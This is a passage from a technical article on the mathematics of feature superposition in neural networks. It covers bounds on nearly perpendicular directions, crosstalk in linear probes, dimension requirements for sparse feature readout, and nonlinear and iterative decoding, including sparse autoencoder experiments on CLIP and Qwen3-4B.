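The exponent is only half as large as in the cap bound because the number of pairs grows with the square of m. Discarding some vectors restores the full exponent. If a pair exceeds the tolerance with probability p, then 1/p random vectors contain fewer than 1/(2p) bad pairs on average. Removing one vector from each bad pair leaves at least 1/(2p) vectors, which is at least ¼·exp(dε²/2).

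For a tolerance of 0.1, the two formulas give the following numbers:

| Dimension d | Orthonormal basis | Random draw, exp(dε²/4) | Cap covering, exp(dε²/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 768 | 7 | 46 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 28,000 | 8 × 10⁸ |
| 12,288 | 12,288 | 2 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

In 768 dimensions, both formulas guarantee fewer vectors than an orthonormal basis, which contains 768 exactly perpendicular ones. Using the exact area of the caps instead of the bound raises the guarantee from 46 vectors to about 180, which is still fewer than 768. With this tolerance, the cap formula starts to guarantee more vectors than the basis contains at about 1,460 dimensions, and the random-draw formula does so at about 3,240.

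The tolerance ε matters more than the dimension d because it is squared in the exponent, so doubling ε to 0.2 has the same effect as quadrupling d. At ε = 0.2 in 768 dimensions, the random-draw formula gives about 2,200 vectors and the cap formula gives about 4.7 million. Saying that a space holds "exponentially many" nearly perpendicular directions is therefore uninformative unless dε² is large.

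### Upper limits at larger tolerances

The Welch bound stops working at ε = 1/√d, but Alon extends the argument. The idea is to raise every entry of the cosine matrix to the power k before using the rank and the trace. The diagonal entries remain 1, while the others shrink from at most ε to at most εᵏ. The rank increases, but only to the number of ways of choosing k of the d coordinates with repetition allowed. If R is this number, the earlier inequality becomes

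m ≤ R(1 − ε²ᵏ)/(1 − Rε²ᵏ),

as long as Rε²ᵏ is less than 1.

Squaring the entries is enough for a tolerance of exactly 1/√d. R is then d(d+1)/2, and the inequality simplifies to m ≤ (d + 1)². The mutually unbiased bases contain d(d+2)/2 directions, about half of this limit.

Larger tolerances need higher powers. For 768 dimensions and ε = 0.1, the best power is k = 19, which gives a limit of about 2 × 10³⁸ directions. Luisto's area bound for the same case is about 10¹³⁴. The three-block construction gives at least 99,072 directions, which is 33 powers of ten below the k = 19 limit.

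By choosing k to suit ε and m, Alon obtains a general rank bound. If an m × m matrix has ones on the diagonal and all its other entries are at most ε in size, with ε between 1/√m and ½, its rank is at least

c·log m/(ε²·log(1/ε)),

where c is a fixed positive constant. Since the rank of the cosine matrix is at most d, this limits the number of directions to exp(C·dε²·log(1/ε)) for another constant C. The lower bound from the caps has dε²/2 in the exponent. For a fixed tolerance, the number of directions therefore grows exponentially with d and no faster, and what remains uncertain is a factor of order log(1/ε) in the exponent.

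Accounts of superposition often cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to show that so many nearly perpendicular directions exist. Given m points in a space of any dimension, the lemma guarantees a linear map into d dimensions that changes every squared distance between the points by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, provided d is greater than about 8·ln(m)/δ². Applying such a map to the origin and the m unit coordinate vectors of an m-dimensional space gives m vectors in d dimensions whose pairwise cosines are at most 2δ/(1 − δ).

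The lemma guarantees far fewer directions than a random draw does. Because the distortion δ has to be about half the tolerance ε, the guaranteed number of vectors grows roughly as exp(dε²/32), with an exponent one eighth of that for a random draw. Luisto calculates that in 768 dimensions a distortion of δ = 1/6 guarantees only 13 vectors, even though it allows cosines of up to 0.4. At a tolerance of 0.1, the space needs more than about 37,000 dimensions before the lemma guarantees more vectors than an orthonormal basis contains. (Luisto gives 29,748 because of a sign error in solving for δ.) The guarantee is weak because the lemma preserves distances in *any* set of points, which is much more than the problem requires.

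The lemma is, however, close to the best possible as a statement about distances. Alon considers m + 1 points whose distances from one another all lie between 1 and 1 + δ. Placing one point at the origin and adjusting the others slightly gives m unit vectors whose inner products are all close to ½. Doubling every entry of their inner-product matrix and then subtracting 1 gives a matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere, and increases the rank by at most 1. The rank bound then shows that the points need at least a constant times log m/(δ²·log(1/δ)) dimensions. Any improvement to the lemma can therefore reduce the number of dimensions by at most a factor of order log(1/δ).

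### 8,000 vectors in 768 dimensions

Since the general bounds say so little about dimensions in the hundreds, Luisto looked for good arrangements by computer, using three methods:

- The simplest draws twice as many random vectors as necessary and discards half of them to reduce the largest cosine.
- Another starts with a random orthonormal basis of a larger space and keeps only the first d coordinates of each vector, again with twice as many vectors as necessary.
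- The last treats the vectors and their opposites as points that repel one another. Each pair has an energy of 1/distanceᵖ, and the program moves the points step by step to reduce the total.

A high power p makes the closest pairs dominate the energy, which helps reduce the largest cosine. The results improved as p rose to about 16 and then worsened, probably because of rounding errors. Reducing the largest cosines directly was not very effective. Choosing which vectors to discard is also hard, because finding the largest acceptable subset of a given collection resembles the clique problem in graph theory, which has no known efficient general method.

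The table compares Luisto's best results in 768 dimensions with the Welch bound and with an estimate for unselected random vectors. The estimate is the cosine that only one pair in the set is expected to exceed.

| Number of vectors | Welch bound | Luisto's best largest cosine | Random vectors, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.017 | 0.032 | 0.17 |
| 2,000 | 0.028 | 0.047 | 0.18 |
| 5,000 | 0.033 | 0.067 | 0.19 |
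| 8,000 | 0.034 | 0.082 | 0.20 |

Arranging 8,000 vectors carefully reduces the largest overlap between any two of them from about 0.2 to 0.082. Luisto concludes that with a tolerance of around 0.1, a 768-dimensional space can hold about ten times as many directions as an orthonormal basis contains.

The structured sets show that this is a considerable underestimate. Any 8,000 of the 99,072 directions in the three-block construction have cosines of at most 0.0625, which beats the best numerical result. The difference is greater when d is a power of 4. For 2,000 vectors in 64 dimensions, the smallest maximum cosine Luisto found is 0.284, while the mutually unbiased bases of that space contain 2,112 directions with cosines of at most 0.125. In these cases the mathematical limit is clearly well below the numerical results, although Luisto suggests that similar results from different methods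 might be weak evidence that the limit is nearby.

The root-mean-square cosine of 8,000 random vectors in 768 dimensions is about 0.036, and by the Welch argument no arrangement of that many vectors can bring it below 0.034. Almost all the improvement a better arrangement could make is therefore in the few pairs, out of 32 million, that happen to lie unusually close together.

A program that minimises the average overlap can easily miss these pairs. Luisto notes that a video by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown packed nearly perpendicular vectors this way, and that the method produced good averages but strong outliers. An extreme case is ten copies of an orthonormal basis in 768 dimensions. These 7,680 vectors have the smallest average squared cosine possible for their number, yet each points in the same direction as nine others.

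## Reading many features from one summed vector

A 4,096-dimensional space can hold 8.4 million directions with a cosine of at most 1/64 between every pair. A network in superposition sums several such directions and later has to recover each feature from the total, where the small overlaps add up. The number of dimensions needed depends mainly on how many features are active at once and whether the readings must be right for every input or only nearly every input.

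### Signal and crosstalk

The network's state for an input is x = Σ zⱼaⱼ, the sum of the features' representation vectors aⱼ, each multiplied by its strength zⱼ. The probe bᵢ for feature i gives the reading ⟨bᵢ, x⟩, which is the signal zᵢ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ plus the crosstalk Σ zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ from the other features. The factor ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ is the probe's gain. When k features are active, the crosstalk has k − 1 terms if feature i is one of them and k terms if not. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a term ⟨bᵢ, ξ⟩, where the noise ξ is anything in the state that does not come from a feature.

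Crosstalk is meaningful only relative to the gain, because halving a probe's length halves both. Borobia and colleagues illustrate this with three unit vectors in a plane, 120° apart, which also serve as their own probes. The Welch bound implies that the largest crosstalk between them is at least 1/2. Shrinking one probe to a tenth of its length and the others to a twentieth reduces the largest crosstalk to 1/20, but also shrinks the signals. Rescaling every probe to a gain of 1 brings the largest crosstalk back to exactly 1/2.

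*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) uses the same idea to define features as linearly represented with interference ε if each has a read-off vector whose error stays small on every data point. Representation vectors that are almost perpendicular to one another can act as their own read-off vectors.

### How large the crosstalk gets

Suppose that every feature has a unit vector that serves as both its representation and its probe, and that the strengths zⱼ lie between −1 and 1. No term of the crosstalk can then exceed the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine in the set, so

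crosstalk ≤ kμ.

The crosstalk approaches this limit only if all k active features have close to the maximum overlap with the probe, and all with the same sign. For the 8.4 million directions in 4,096 dimensions, μ is 1/64. With any 20 features active, crosstalk can raise the reading of an absent feature to at most 20/64, or about 0.31, while a fully present feature reads at least 0.70.

For random directions, the crosstalk is usually much smaller than kμ. The sum of k nearly perpendicular unit vectors has a length of about √k. The probe of an absent feature is one more random direction, unrelated to the sum, so its cosine with the sum is typically about 1/√d. Multiplying the two gives

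typical crosstalk ≈ √(k/d).

If the strengths differ, Σzⱼ² replaces k. One feature at full strength therefore contributes as much to the typical crosstalk as a hundred at a tenth of that strength.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, derive the exact distribution of the readings for vectors with independent, normally distributed entries of variance 1/d, whose lengths are close to 1. If k features are fully present, the reading of an absent feature has mean 0 and variance k/d, and the reading of a present one has mean 1 and variance (k + 1)/d. The other active features contribute k − 1 of that k + 1, and random variation in the squared length of the feature's own vector contributes 2. The readings are not independent, because those of absent features all scale with the length of the same sum. An unusually long sum can therefore produce many errors at once.

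The table compares typical crosstalk with the worst-case limit for a million random directions and 20 active features. The coherence is estimated as the cosine that only one pair in the set is expected to exceed.

| Dimension d | Typical crosstalk, √(k/d) | Coherence μ | Worst-case limit, kμ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 5.0 |
| 4,096 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 2.2 |
| 12,288 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 1.3 |

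A signal of 1 stands out clearly from crosstalk of 0.07, but a limit of 2.2 guarantees nothing.

Choosing better probes does little to reduce the typical crosstalk of random directions. Borobia and colleagues derive the best probe for any given set of representation vectors aⱼ. Let S = Σ aⱼaⱼᵀ, summed over all features, and let hᵢ = ⟨aᵢ, S⁻¹aᵢ⟩. Among probes for feature i with a gain of 1, the vector S⁻¹aᵢ/hᵢ has the smallest sum of squared inner products with the other representation vectors, and that sum is 1/hᵢ − 1.

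The numbers hᵢ always add up to d. If they are all equal, the sum for each feature is (m − d)/d, which is the Welch minimum. Borobia and colleagues tested seven random sets with 4.5 to 85 times as many vectors as dimensions. With the best probes, the average squared crosstalk was within 0.05 percent of the minimum in every set.

If each of m random vectors in d dimensions acts as its own probe, the squared crosstalk from the other features sums to about m/d on average. The best probes reduce this sum by a fraction d/m. This halves it when there are twice as many features as dimensions, but removes only 0.4 percent of it when there are a million features in 4,096 dimensions.

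### A guarantee for every input

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions are enough for every reading to be within ε of the true strength, for every input with at most k active features and strengths between −1 and 1. This is a uniform guarantee, since one fixed set of vectors has to work for all allowed inputs. Their construction takes three steps:

1. Use the same unit vector as representation and probe. The error is then at most kμ, so a coherence below ε/k is enough.
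2. Draw m vectors of random signs, scaled to length one. By the bound for pairs in the previous section, the probability that any pair has a cosine beyond ±μ is less than m²·exp(−dμ²/2).
3. Set μ = ε/k and choose d large enough to bring this probability down to δ.

The result is

d = (2k²/ε²)·(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)),

which is of order k² log m for a fixed error. Doubling the number of active features quadruples the number of dimensions, whereas squaring the total number of features only about doubles it. A space can therefore still hold exponentially many linearly readable features.

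For example, suppose 20 of a million features are active and each reading has to be within 1/2 of the truth, which is enough to tell an absent feature from a fully present one with a threshold of 1/2. The coherence then has to be below 1/40. For the draw to succeed with 99 percent probability, the formula requires about 103,000 dimensions.

The same argument appears in earlier work on hyperdimensional computing, which represents each symbol by a random high-dimensional vector, called a codeword, and a set of symbols by the sum of their codewords. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing, 2020) shows that if the coherence is below 1/(2k), a symbol belongs to a set of up to k symbols exactly when the dot product of its codeword with the sum exceeds half the squared codeword length.

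### Why about k² dimensions are necessary

The coherence argument shows that order k² log m dimensions are enough, and the Welch bound shows that the number must grow roughly as k² even with better-chosen probes. The version of the bound for separate probes with a gain of 1 implies that, for at least one probe, the squared inner products with the other features' representation vectors sum to at least (m − d)/d.

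Let T be the sum of the k largest absolute values among these inner products. None of the others exceeds T/k in absolute value, so the squares of all the inner products sum to at most T² + mT²/k². If m is much larger than both d and k², T must be at least about k/√d. An input with only those k features active, at strengths of 1 or −1 chosen so that all the contributions have the same sign, produces crosstalk of magnitude T. The worst-case crosstalk is therefore at least about k/√d for any choice of vectors and probes. This bound is √k times the typical crosstalk of random directions.

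Garg and colleagues prove a stronger result. For representation vectors and probes to keep the error below ε for every allowed input, the number of dimensions must also grow with the number of features.

1. **Gains.** Inputs with a single fully active feature show that every gain lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.
2. **Rank.** The m × m matrix of inner products ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ has rank at most d, and dividing each row by its gain puts ones on the diagonal. By Alon's rank bound, if d is too small, some entry off the diagonal must be larger than ε/k in absolute value.
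3. **Submatrices.** This gives only one interfering pair, but the same argument applies to the rows and columns of any r features. Take r = m/(4k + 1). If d is below a constant times (k²/log k)·log(m/k), every group of r features contains a pair in which one feature contributes more than ε/k to the reading of the other.
4. **Turán's theorem.** Draw a graph with one point per feature and join every interfering pair. No group of r points is free of joined pairs. Turán's theorem limits how few edges such a graph can have, and here the minimum is m²/(2r) − m/2. Divided among m probes, this comes to 2k per probe, so at least one probe receives more than ε/k from each of 2k other features.
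5. **Same sign.** Among those 2k features, at least k interfere in the same direction. An input with exactly these k features at full strength produces crosstalk above ε, which contradicts the assumption.

The number of dimensions must therefore be at least of order (k²/log k)·log(m/k). For a fixed error, the construction's k² log m is larger by a factor of only about log k. Shi and colleagues state the lower bound for a fixed error below 1/2, sufficiently many features, and between 2 and order log m active features. Its constant is unspecified, so the bound can't be used to calculate the number of dimensions needed in the example with a million features.

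The restriction to small errors is natural because if errors of more than 1 were acceptable, a probe of length zero would be enough. Its reading would always be 0, and every strength is between −1 and 1, so the error would never exceed 1.

### A guarantee for a typical input

Far fewer dimensions are enough if the readings only have to be right for nearly every input. Thomas and colleagues show that order k log m dimensions suffice for any one set of k symbols chosen before the codewords are drawn. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves a version with explicit constants that allows any strengths between −1 and 1, as long as they do not depend on the random directions.

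The proof follows the same steps as the one for two vectors of random signs. If c is the cosine between two random directions, the average of exp(λc) is at most exp(λ²/(2d)). The crosstalk is a sum of at most k independent cosines, each multiplied by a strength of at most 1, so the corresponding average is at most exp(kλ²/(2d)). Markov's inequality with λ = dε/k then gives

probability that the crosstalk is at least ε in size ≤ 2·exp(−dε²/(2k)).

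This is the bound for a single pair of directions with d/k in place of d. Reading a feature from a sum of 20 others in 4,096 dimensions is therefore about as reliable as expecting two random directions to be nearly perpendicular in 205 dimensions. Adding up the probabilities for all m features shows that every reading is within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2m/δ).

For a million features, 20 of them active, an error of 1/2 and a failure probability of 1 percent, the bound gives about 3,060 dimensions. It is slightly loose, since treating the crosstalk as normally distributed gives about 2,630.

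Vompa tested such a normal approximation in simulations with up to 24 active features, 4,096 total features and 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials for each combination of these settings. The predicted failure rate got closer to the observed rate as failures became rarer, and reliable reading requires failures to be rare.

The required number of dimensions depends more strongly on the error tolerance than on the number of features. If the weakest active feature has a strength of only 0.2, the error has to stay below 0.1 to distinguish that feature from the absent ones, and the required number of dimensions rises 25-fold, to about 76,000.

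Noise also uses up tolerance, so Vompa's theorem reserves one share for it and leaves the rest for crosstalk. Reserving half for noise quadruples the required dimensions, from 3,060 to about 12,200. As Vompa notes, only the total error matters in practice, and the variances of independent noise and crosstalk add, so a fixed split is stricter than necessary.

### Every input, or almost every input

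The dimension required grows with k for the typical guarantee and with roughly k² for the uniform one. These results do not conflict, because they put "for every input" and "with high probability" in a different order. Under the uniform guarantee, 99 percent of draws give directions that work for every input. Under the typical guarantee, each input is read correctly in 99 percent of draws, but different draws may fail on different inputs, so almost any one set of directions may misread some inputs.

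There are about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ ways to choose 20 features from a million. Under the typical guarantee, up to 1 percent of these combinations, or about 4 × 10⁹⁹, can fail on average over the draws.

Anyone who knows the vectors can also easily construct inputs that will be misread. For any probe in 3,060 dimensions, they can activate the 20 other features whose vectors have the largest cosines with it, with matching signs. This produces crosstalk of about 1.6, so an absent feature reads higher than a fully present one normally would.

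One can also turn the typical guarantee into a uniform one. Because the error depends linearly on the strengths, it is enough to check inputs in which 20 features have strength 1 or −1. There are about 4 × 10¹⁰⁷ of these. If each fails with probability below 1 percent divided by this number, then with 99 percent probability none fails. The required number of dimensions depends on the failure probability only through its logarithm, so it rises from 3,060 to about 43,000. The logarithm of the number of inputs is roughly proportional to k, which explains the second factor of k.

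The figure of 103,000 therefore reflects the method of proof more than the difficulty of the task. Multiplying the largest cosine by 20 assumes that one probe could have 20 such extreme overlaps, which random directions practically never produce. The structured directions from the previous section do much better still:

| Guarantee for m = 10⁶, k = 20, error 1/2 | Directions | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
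| A typical input | Random | 3,060 |
| Every input, using the largest cosine | Random | 103,000 |
| Every input, counting the inputs | Random | 43,000 |
| Every input | Mutually unbiased bases | 4,096 |

The uniform guarantee requires at least 400 dimensions for any choice of vectors and probes, by the Welch bound argument with gains as low as 1/2. So with only 20 active features, reading every input correctly need not take many more dimensions than Vompa's formula gives for a typical input.

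The difference becomes unavoidable when many more features are active. With 300 of a million features active, by the Welch argument, making every input safe needs at least 76,000 dimensions, while about 46,000 are enough for a typical input.

The typical guarantee suits ordinary inputs, but it assumes that the directions are unrelated to which features occur together. Training can break this assumption. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and can end up with similar directions. Their overlap helps when both are present, but it can cause errors in reading "Christmas in July".

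### What has to be nearly perpendicular

So far, each feature's probe has mostly been the same as its representation vector. Allowing the two to differ makes very different arrangements possible. Garg and colleagues construct one in which all the representation vectors point in nearly the same direction, and so do all the probes, yet every feature can still be read.

They start with nearly perpendicular unit vectors c₁, …, cₘ and add one long vector to all the representation vectors and a different long vector to all the probes. The calculation is simplest if the long vectors lie along two extra coordinates:

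aᵢ = (cᵢ, λ, 0) and bᵢ = (cᵢ, 0, λ).

The inner product of bᵢ and aⱼ is ⟨cᵢ, cⱼ⟩, because the λ in each vector is multiplied by a zero in the other. The value of λ therefore does not change any reading. But with λ = 10, any two representation vectors have a cosine of about 100/101, or an angle of about 8°, and so do any two probes. The cosine between a feature's own probe and its representation vector is 1/101, so they are almost perpendicular.

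The construction works because crosstalk depends only on the inner products between one feature's probe and the other features' representation vectors. Two features of a trained network therefore do not necessarily interfere just because their representation vectors are similar.

Garg and colleagues connect this to sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break a model's internal states into sums of a few learned directions. A sparse autoencoder has one set of weights for detecting features and another for rebuilding the state, and researchers have been unsure which set contains the "true" feature directions. In this framework they don't need to choose, because the detection weights correspond to probes and the rebuilding weights to representation vectors.

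The arrangement makes the readings more sensitive to noise. With λ = 10, each probe is about ten times as long and multiplies any noise in the last coordinate by ten. The state also becomes much longer. Twenty fully active features put 200 into the first extra coordinate, while the part of the state that distinguishes them is only about 4.5 long. If the network scales the state to a fixed length, as language models commonly do, one feature's signal shrinks from about a fifth of that length to a two-hundredth. The crosstalk shrinks by the same factor, but noise added after the scaling does not.

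Limiting the lengths of the vectors rules out such arrangements. In the earlier example with "cat" at (1, 0) and "happy" at (0.6, 0.8), the probe (1, −0.75) read "cat" perfectly without crosstalk from "happy", but its length is 1.25. If probes can be at most 1 long, the best probe perpendicular to "happy" is (0.8, −0.6), and it reads only 0.8 from a text about a cat. In general, if two unit representation vectors have cosine c, a probe that reads one perfectly and ignores the other must be at least 1/√(1 − c²) long, which is about 7.1 when c is 0.99.

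Garg and colleagues prove that if no representation vector or probe is longer than γ and the error is below ε, the cosine between a feature's probe and its representation vector is at least (1 − ε)/γ². When γ is 1 and the error tends to zero, this cosine tends to 1, and the representation vectors of different features become perpendicular.

Representation vectors don't have to be exactly orthogonal if we can tolerate small errors in the readings. For example, if a reading of 0.99 is acceptable in place of 1, two unit vectors can have a cosine of 0.14 and still have probes of length one that remove all the crosstalk between them.

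### When too many features are active at once

The guarantees above all depend on sparsity. Without it, the number of dimensions imposes a much stricter limit. Suppose that the strengths of the m features are uncorrelated and all have variance σ². Shi and colleagues show that for any representation vectors and linear probes,

average total squared error ≥ (m − d)σ².

To see why, let M be the matrix of inner products ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩. The readings are Mz and the errors are (M − I)z, where I is the identity matrix. Because the strengths are uncorrelated with equal variance, the average total squared error is at least σ² times the sum of the squared entries of M − I. The rank of M is at most d, so M sends at least m − d perpendicular unit vectors to zero. M − I reverses each of these vectors, so each contributes 1 to the sum.

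If the strengths average zero, answering 0 for every feature gives a total squared error of mσ². Linear readings can therefore remove at most a fraction d/m of the error. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.4 percent.

Probes with a gain of 1 have much larger errors. Shi and colleagues calculate that when the unit vectors are spread as evenly as possible and each serves as its own probe, the error is m/d times the minimum. In the example, the squared error for each feature is about 243 times the feature's variance. The probes that achieve the minimum have a gain of only d/m, or about 0.004, so they barely respond to the features.

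The same inequality holds for sparse features, but it does them much less harm. Suppose that each of a million features is active with a probability of 20 in a million, at strength 1 or −1. The smallest possible total squared error is about 20, but readings close to zero achieve it without identifying any feature. Probes with a gain of 1 have a much larger total squared error, about 4,900. Over a million readings, the typical error is then 0.07 per reading, which is small compared with the difference between 0 and 1.

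If half of the million features were active instead, the typical crosstalk in 4,096 dimensions would be about 11, far larger than the signal. Readings become unreliable with far fewer active features than that. With the same tolerance of 1/2 and failure probability of 1 percent, Vompa's formula allows 26 active features in 4,096 dimensions and 80 in 12,288, or about one per 153 dimensions.

The limit need not hold for correlated features. If a million features are all fixed weighted sums of 4,096 underlying quantities, a 4,096-dimensional vector can store those quantities, and linear probes can read every feature exactly, even when all of them are active. More generally, when a d-dimensional vector stores m features that average zero, the smallest possible error is the sum of the m − d smallest eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, which are the features' variances along perpendicular axes.

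## Thresholds, nonlinear decoding and later layers

When features vary independently and outnumber the dimensions, linear probes cannot read all their strengths exactly. It is easier to tell whether each feature is present. If a probe reads 0.3 for an absent feature, whose true strength is 0, and 0.7 for a present one, whose true strength is 1, both readings are off by 0.3, but a threshold of 0.5 classifies both correctly. Borobia and colleagues therefore distinguish the strengths of the features, which crosstalk distorts, from the set of active features, which a threshold can recover without error.

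A threshold works if the readout of every absent feature is below it and the readout of every present feature is above it. Vompa notes that such a threshold exists whenever the largest crosstalk on an absent feature plus the largest crosstalk on a present one is less than the strength of the weakest present feature.

The best threshold is usually away from the midpoint, and Li and colleagues show that it leaves more room on the side with more cases. With 20 of a million features active, nearly a million absent features could each produce a false positive, but only 20 present ones could produce a false negative, so the threshold should be above the midpoint. If crosstalk follows a normal distribution, getting every answer right with 99 percent probability takes about 2,500 dimensions at a threshold of 0.5 and about 1,700 at 0.62.

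### Two features on a line, three in a plane

Neural networks usually apply a nonlinear step to each reading. The most common one, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Shi and colleagues give two examples small enough to work out by hand.

In the first, a single dimension stores two features, with representation vectors 1 and −1. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and always at strength 1. The state x is therefore 1 if only the first feature is present, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if both or neither are.

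The best linear prediction of the first feature is p + x/2. It explains exactly half of the feature's variance, however rare the features are, because it has to fall as far for x = −1 as it rises for x = 1. Reading the first feature as ReLU(x) and the second as ReLU(−x) avoids this. These readings are wrong only when both features are present, which happens with probability p². Since each feature has variance p(1 − p), the share of variance explained is

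1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This is 89 percent for p = 0.1 and 99 percent for p = 0.01. If p is above 1/3, the linear prediction does better.

Although the linear prediction estimates the value poorly, it works well as a classifier. With a threshold between p and p + 1/2, it classifies every input correctly except the one with both features, where the ReLU also fails. A low score for a linear probe therefore does not show that a feature is missing from the state.

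The second example uses the three unit vectors from the previous section, which lie 120° apart in a plane and serve as their own probes. If one feature is active at strength t, its probe gives t and the other two give −t/2. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so all three values are exact.

If two features are active at strength 1, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The ReLU gives only half the true strengths, but a threshold of 1/4 still classifies all three features correctly. If all three are equally active, their vectors cancel and the state is zero, the same as when none is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

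Borobia and colleagues derive exactly when thresholds fail for features of strength 0 or 1. A linear classifier for a feature exists unless some weighted average of states with the feature equals a weighted average of states without it. Solving a linear program gives the smallest number of active features at which such a collision is possible, which is two for the pair on the line and three for the vectors in the plane. When m is much larger than d, no arrangement of vectors can avoid collisions once more than about d/2 features are active.

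### Why a ReLU does not remove the quadratic growth

In the previous section, reading every k-sparse input accurately took a number of dimensions that grew almost as k². Garg and colleagues prove that asking only for correct yes-or-no answers does not change this. Suppose that each feature is either 0 or 1 and has its own probe and threshold, and that every answer is correct for every input with at most k active features. If k is below √m, then d must be at least of order

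(k²/log k)·log(m/k).

The proof reuses the argument for accurate values:

1. An input with no active features reads 0 and has to give a no, while an input with only feature i has to give a yes. The probe's gain is therefore positive. After scaling it to 1, the threshold is at least 0 and below 1.
2. If d is too small, the rank bound and Turán's theorem produce a probe that receives crosstalk larger than 2/k in size, all with the same sign, from k other features.
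3. If the crosstalk is positive, activating those k features without feature i gives a reading above 2, and so a false yes.
4. If it is negative, activating feature i with k − 1 of them gives a reading below 1 − 2(k − 1)/k. For k of at least 2 this is not above zero, so the answer is a false no.

(Garg and colleagues use 1/k in place of 2/k, which covers only positive crosstalk. The change affects only the constant.)

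Adding a bias and a ReLU does not help either, because both preserve the order of the readings. If the ReLU's output is positive exactly when a feature is present, the linear reading already exceeds some threshold exactly when the feature is present. The same holds for any other increasing activation function.

The two small examples are consistent with this theorem. In both, the ReLU improved the values but did not enlarge the set of inputs that a linear classifier could handle. The share of variance explained approached 100 percent because the failing combination became rare, whereas the theorem requires every combination to work. For typical inputs, linear readings already need only about k log m dimensions.

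### Compressed sensing

Decoding all the features jointly, instead of one at a time, removes the quadratic growth. Compressed sensing studies this kind of decoding, and Candès, Tao, Donoho and others published its main results in the mid-2000s. The decoder is given the representation vectors and searches for strengths that reproduce the state exactly. With more features than dimensions there are infinitely many solutions, so it picks the one with the smallest ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute strengths. This favours solutions with few active features, and a computer can find the minimum efficiently.

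The earlier example used the representation vectors (1, 0) for "cat", (0.6, 0.8) for "happy" and (0.8, −0.6) for "French". A text that is only happy has the state (0.6, 0.8). "Happy" at strength 1 gives this state, but so does "cat" at 1.67 combined with "French" at −1.33. The first solution has an ℓ₁ norm of 1 and the second a norm of 3. The decoder chooses the first and correctly reads "cat" as 0, whereas a linear probe along the cat vector would read 0.6.

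Two dimensions are not enough for the decoder to recover two active features. The cheerful French text has the state (1.4, 0.2), and its true strengths add up to 2. A mixture of "cat" at 1.25 and "happy" at 0.25 gives the same state with a sum of 1.5, so the decoder picks that mixture instead.

With enough dimensions, such errors disappear. As Garg and colleagues recount, there are representation vectors for which ℓ₁ minimisation recovers every k-sparse input exactly with

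d of order k log(m/k).

Suitable random vectors are enough because they nearly preserve the length of every combination of up to 2k features, a condition called restricted isometry. Two different k-sparse inputs then cannot produce the same state, because their difference is a nonzero combination of at most 2k features and so cannot have zero length. Shi and colleagues point out that this condition is stronger than requiring each pair of vectors to be nearly orthogonal. The three vectors in the plane are spread as widely as possible but still add up to zero.

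For 20 active features out of a million, k ln(m/k) is about 216, and the number of dimensions needed is a constant multiple of this. The guarantee covers every input, like the uniform guarantee for linear readings, but the number of dimensions it requires grows only in proportion to k, apart from the logarithm. Without noise, the decoder recovers the exact strength of each feature, so weak features need no more dimensions than strong ones. With noise, the error stays in proportion to the noise.

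The drawback is that the decoder has to solve an optimisation problem involving all m features for each input, which takes far more computation than one layer of ReLUs.

### Subtracting the crosstalk

Iterative decoders reach similar accuracy through repeated linear readings. The simplest, matching pursuit, takes the largest reading, subtracts that feature's contribution from the state and reads the remainder. For the happy text, the three probes read 0.6 for "cat", 1 for "happy" and 0 for "French". Subtracting the happy vector leaves nothing, so the decoder stops and correctly reports "happy" as the only active feature.

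This works particularly well when feature strengths differ widely. In 768 dimensions, a feature of strength 1 typically causes crosstalk of about 0.036, which could easily hide another feature of strength 0.05. After the decoder subtracts the strong feature, it can easily read the weak one.

Other methods revise all their estimates in each round. Iterative hard thresholding reads the part of the state that the current estimates do not explain, uses it to correct every estimate and keeps the k largest. A related method shrinks all the estimates towards zero instead of keeping only the k largest, and approximately solves the ℓ₁ problem.

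Vompa applied these ideas to sparse autoencoders, which normally compute all their features in a single step. One version added rounds of hard thresholding, and another used matching pursuit. Vompa trained them on the internal states of the image model CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B, with four times as many features as dimensions and 32 active features allowed. The added loss in the table measures how much worse the model performed when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the model's internal state.

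| Encoder | CLIP: variance explained | CLIP: added loss | Qwen3-4B: added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 70.0% | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| Hard thresholding, 4 rounds | 75.1% | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| Hard thresholding, 16 rounds | 75.8% | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 rounds | 76.2% | 0.020 | 0.041 |

On CLIP, both iterative methods cut the added loss by roughly half or more. On Qwen3-4B, matching pursuit cut it by more than half, but extra rounds of hard thresholding increased it. Vompa attributes this to a few extremely strong features in the language model, which matching pursuit removes first. All the encoders explained about 99.9 percent of the variance in Qwen3-4B, so the difference in added loss did not show up in that measure.

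Researchers attach these decoders to a network from outside. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can in principle carry out similar iterative decoding across their layers. According to Vompa, the connection between this theory and what language models actually do is speculative.

### Computing new features in shared neurons

A network must recover stored features and compute new ones from them at each layer. A layer with about d neurons cannot give each of m features its own neuron. In computation in superposition, the layer computes more new features than it has neurons by using each neuron for many of them.

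The standard test case is AND, which is true when two features are both present. A single threshold unit can compute it from a state in superposition. If the probe is the sum of the two representation vectors, the reading is about 2 when both features are present, 1 when only one is, and 0 when neither is, so a threshold of 3/2 separates the first case from the other two.

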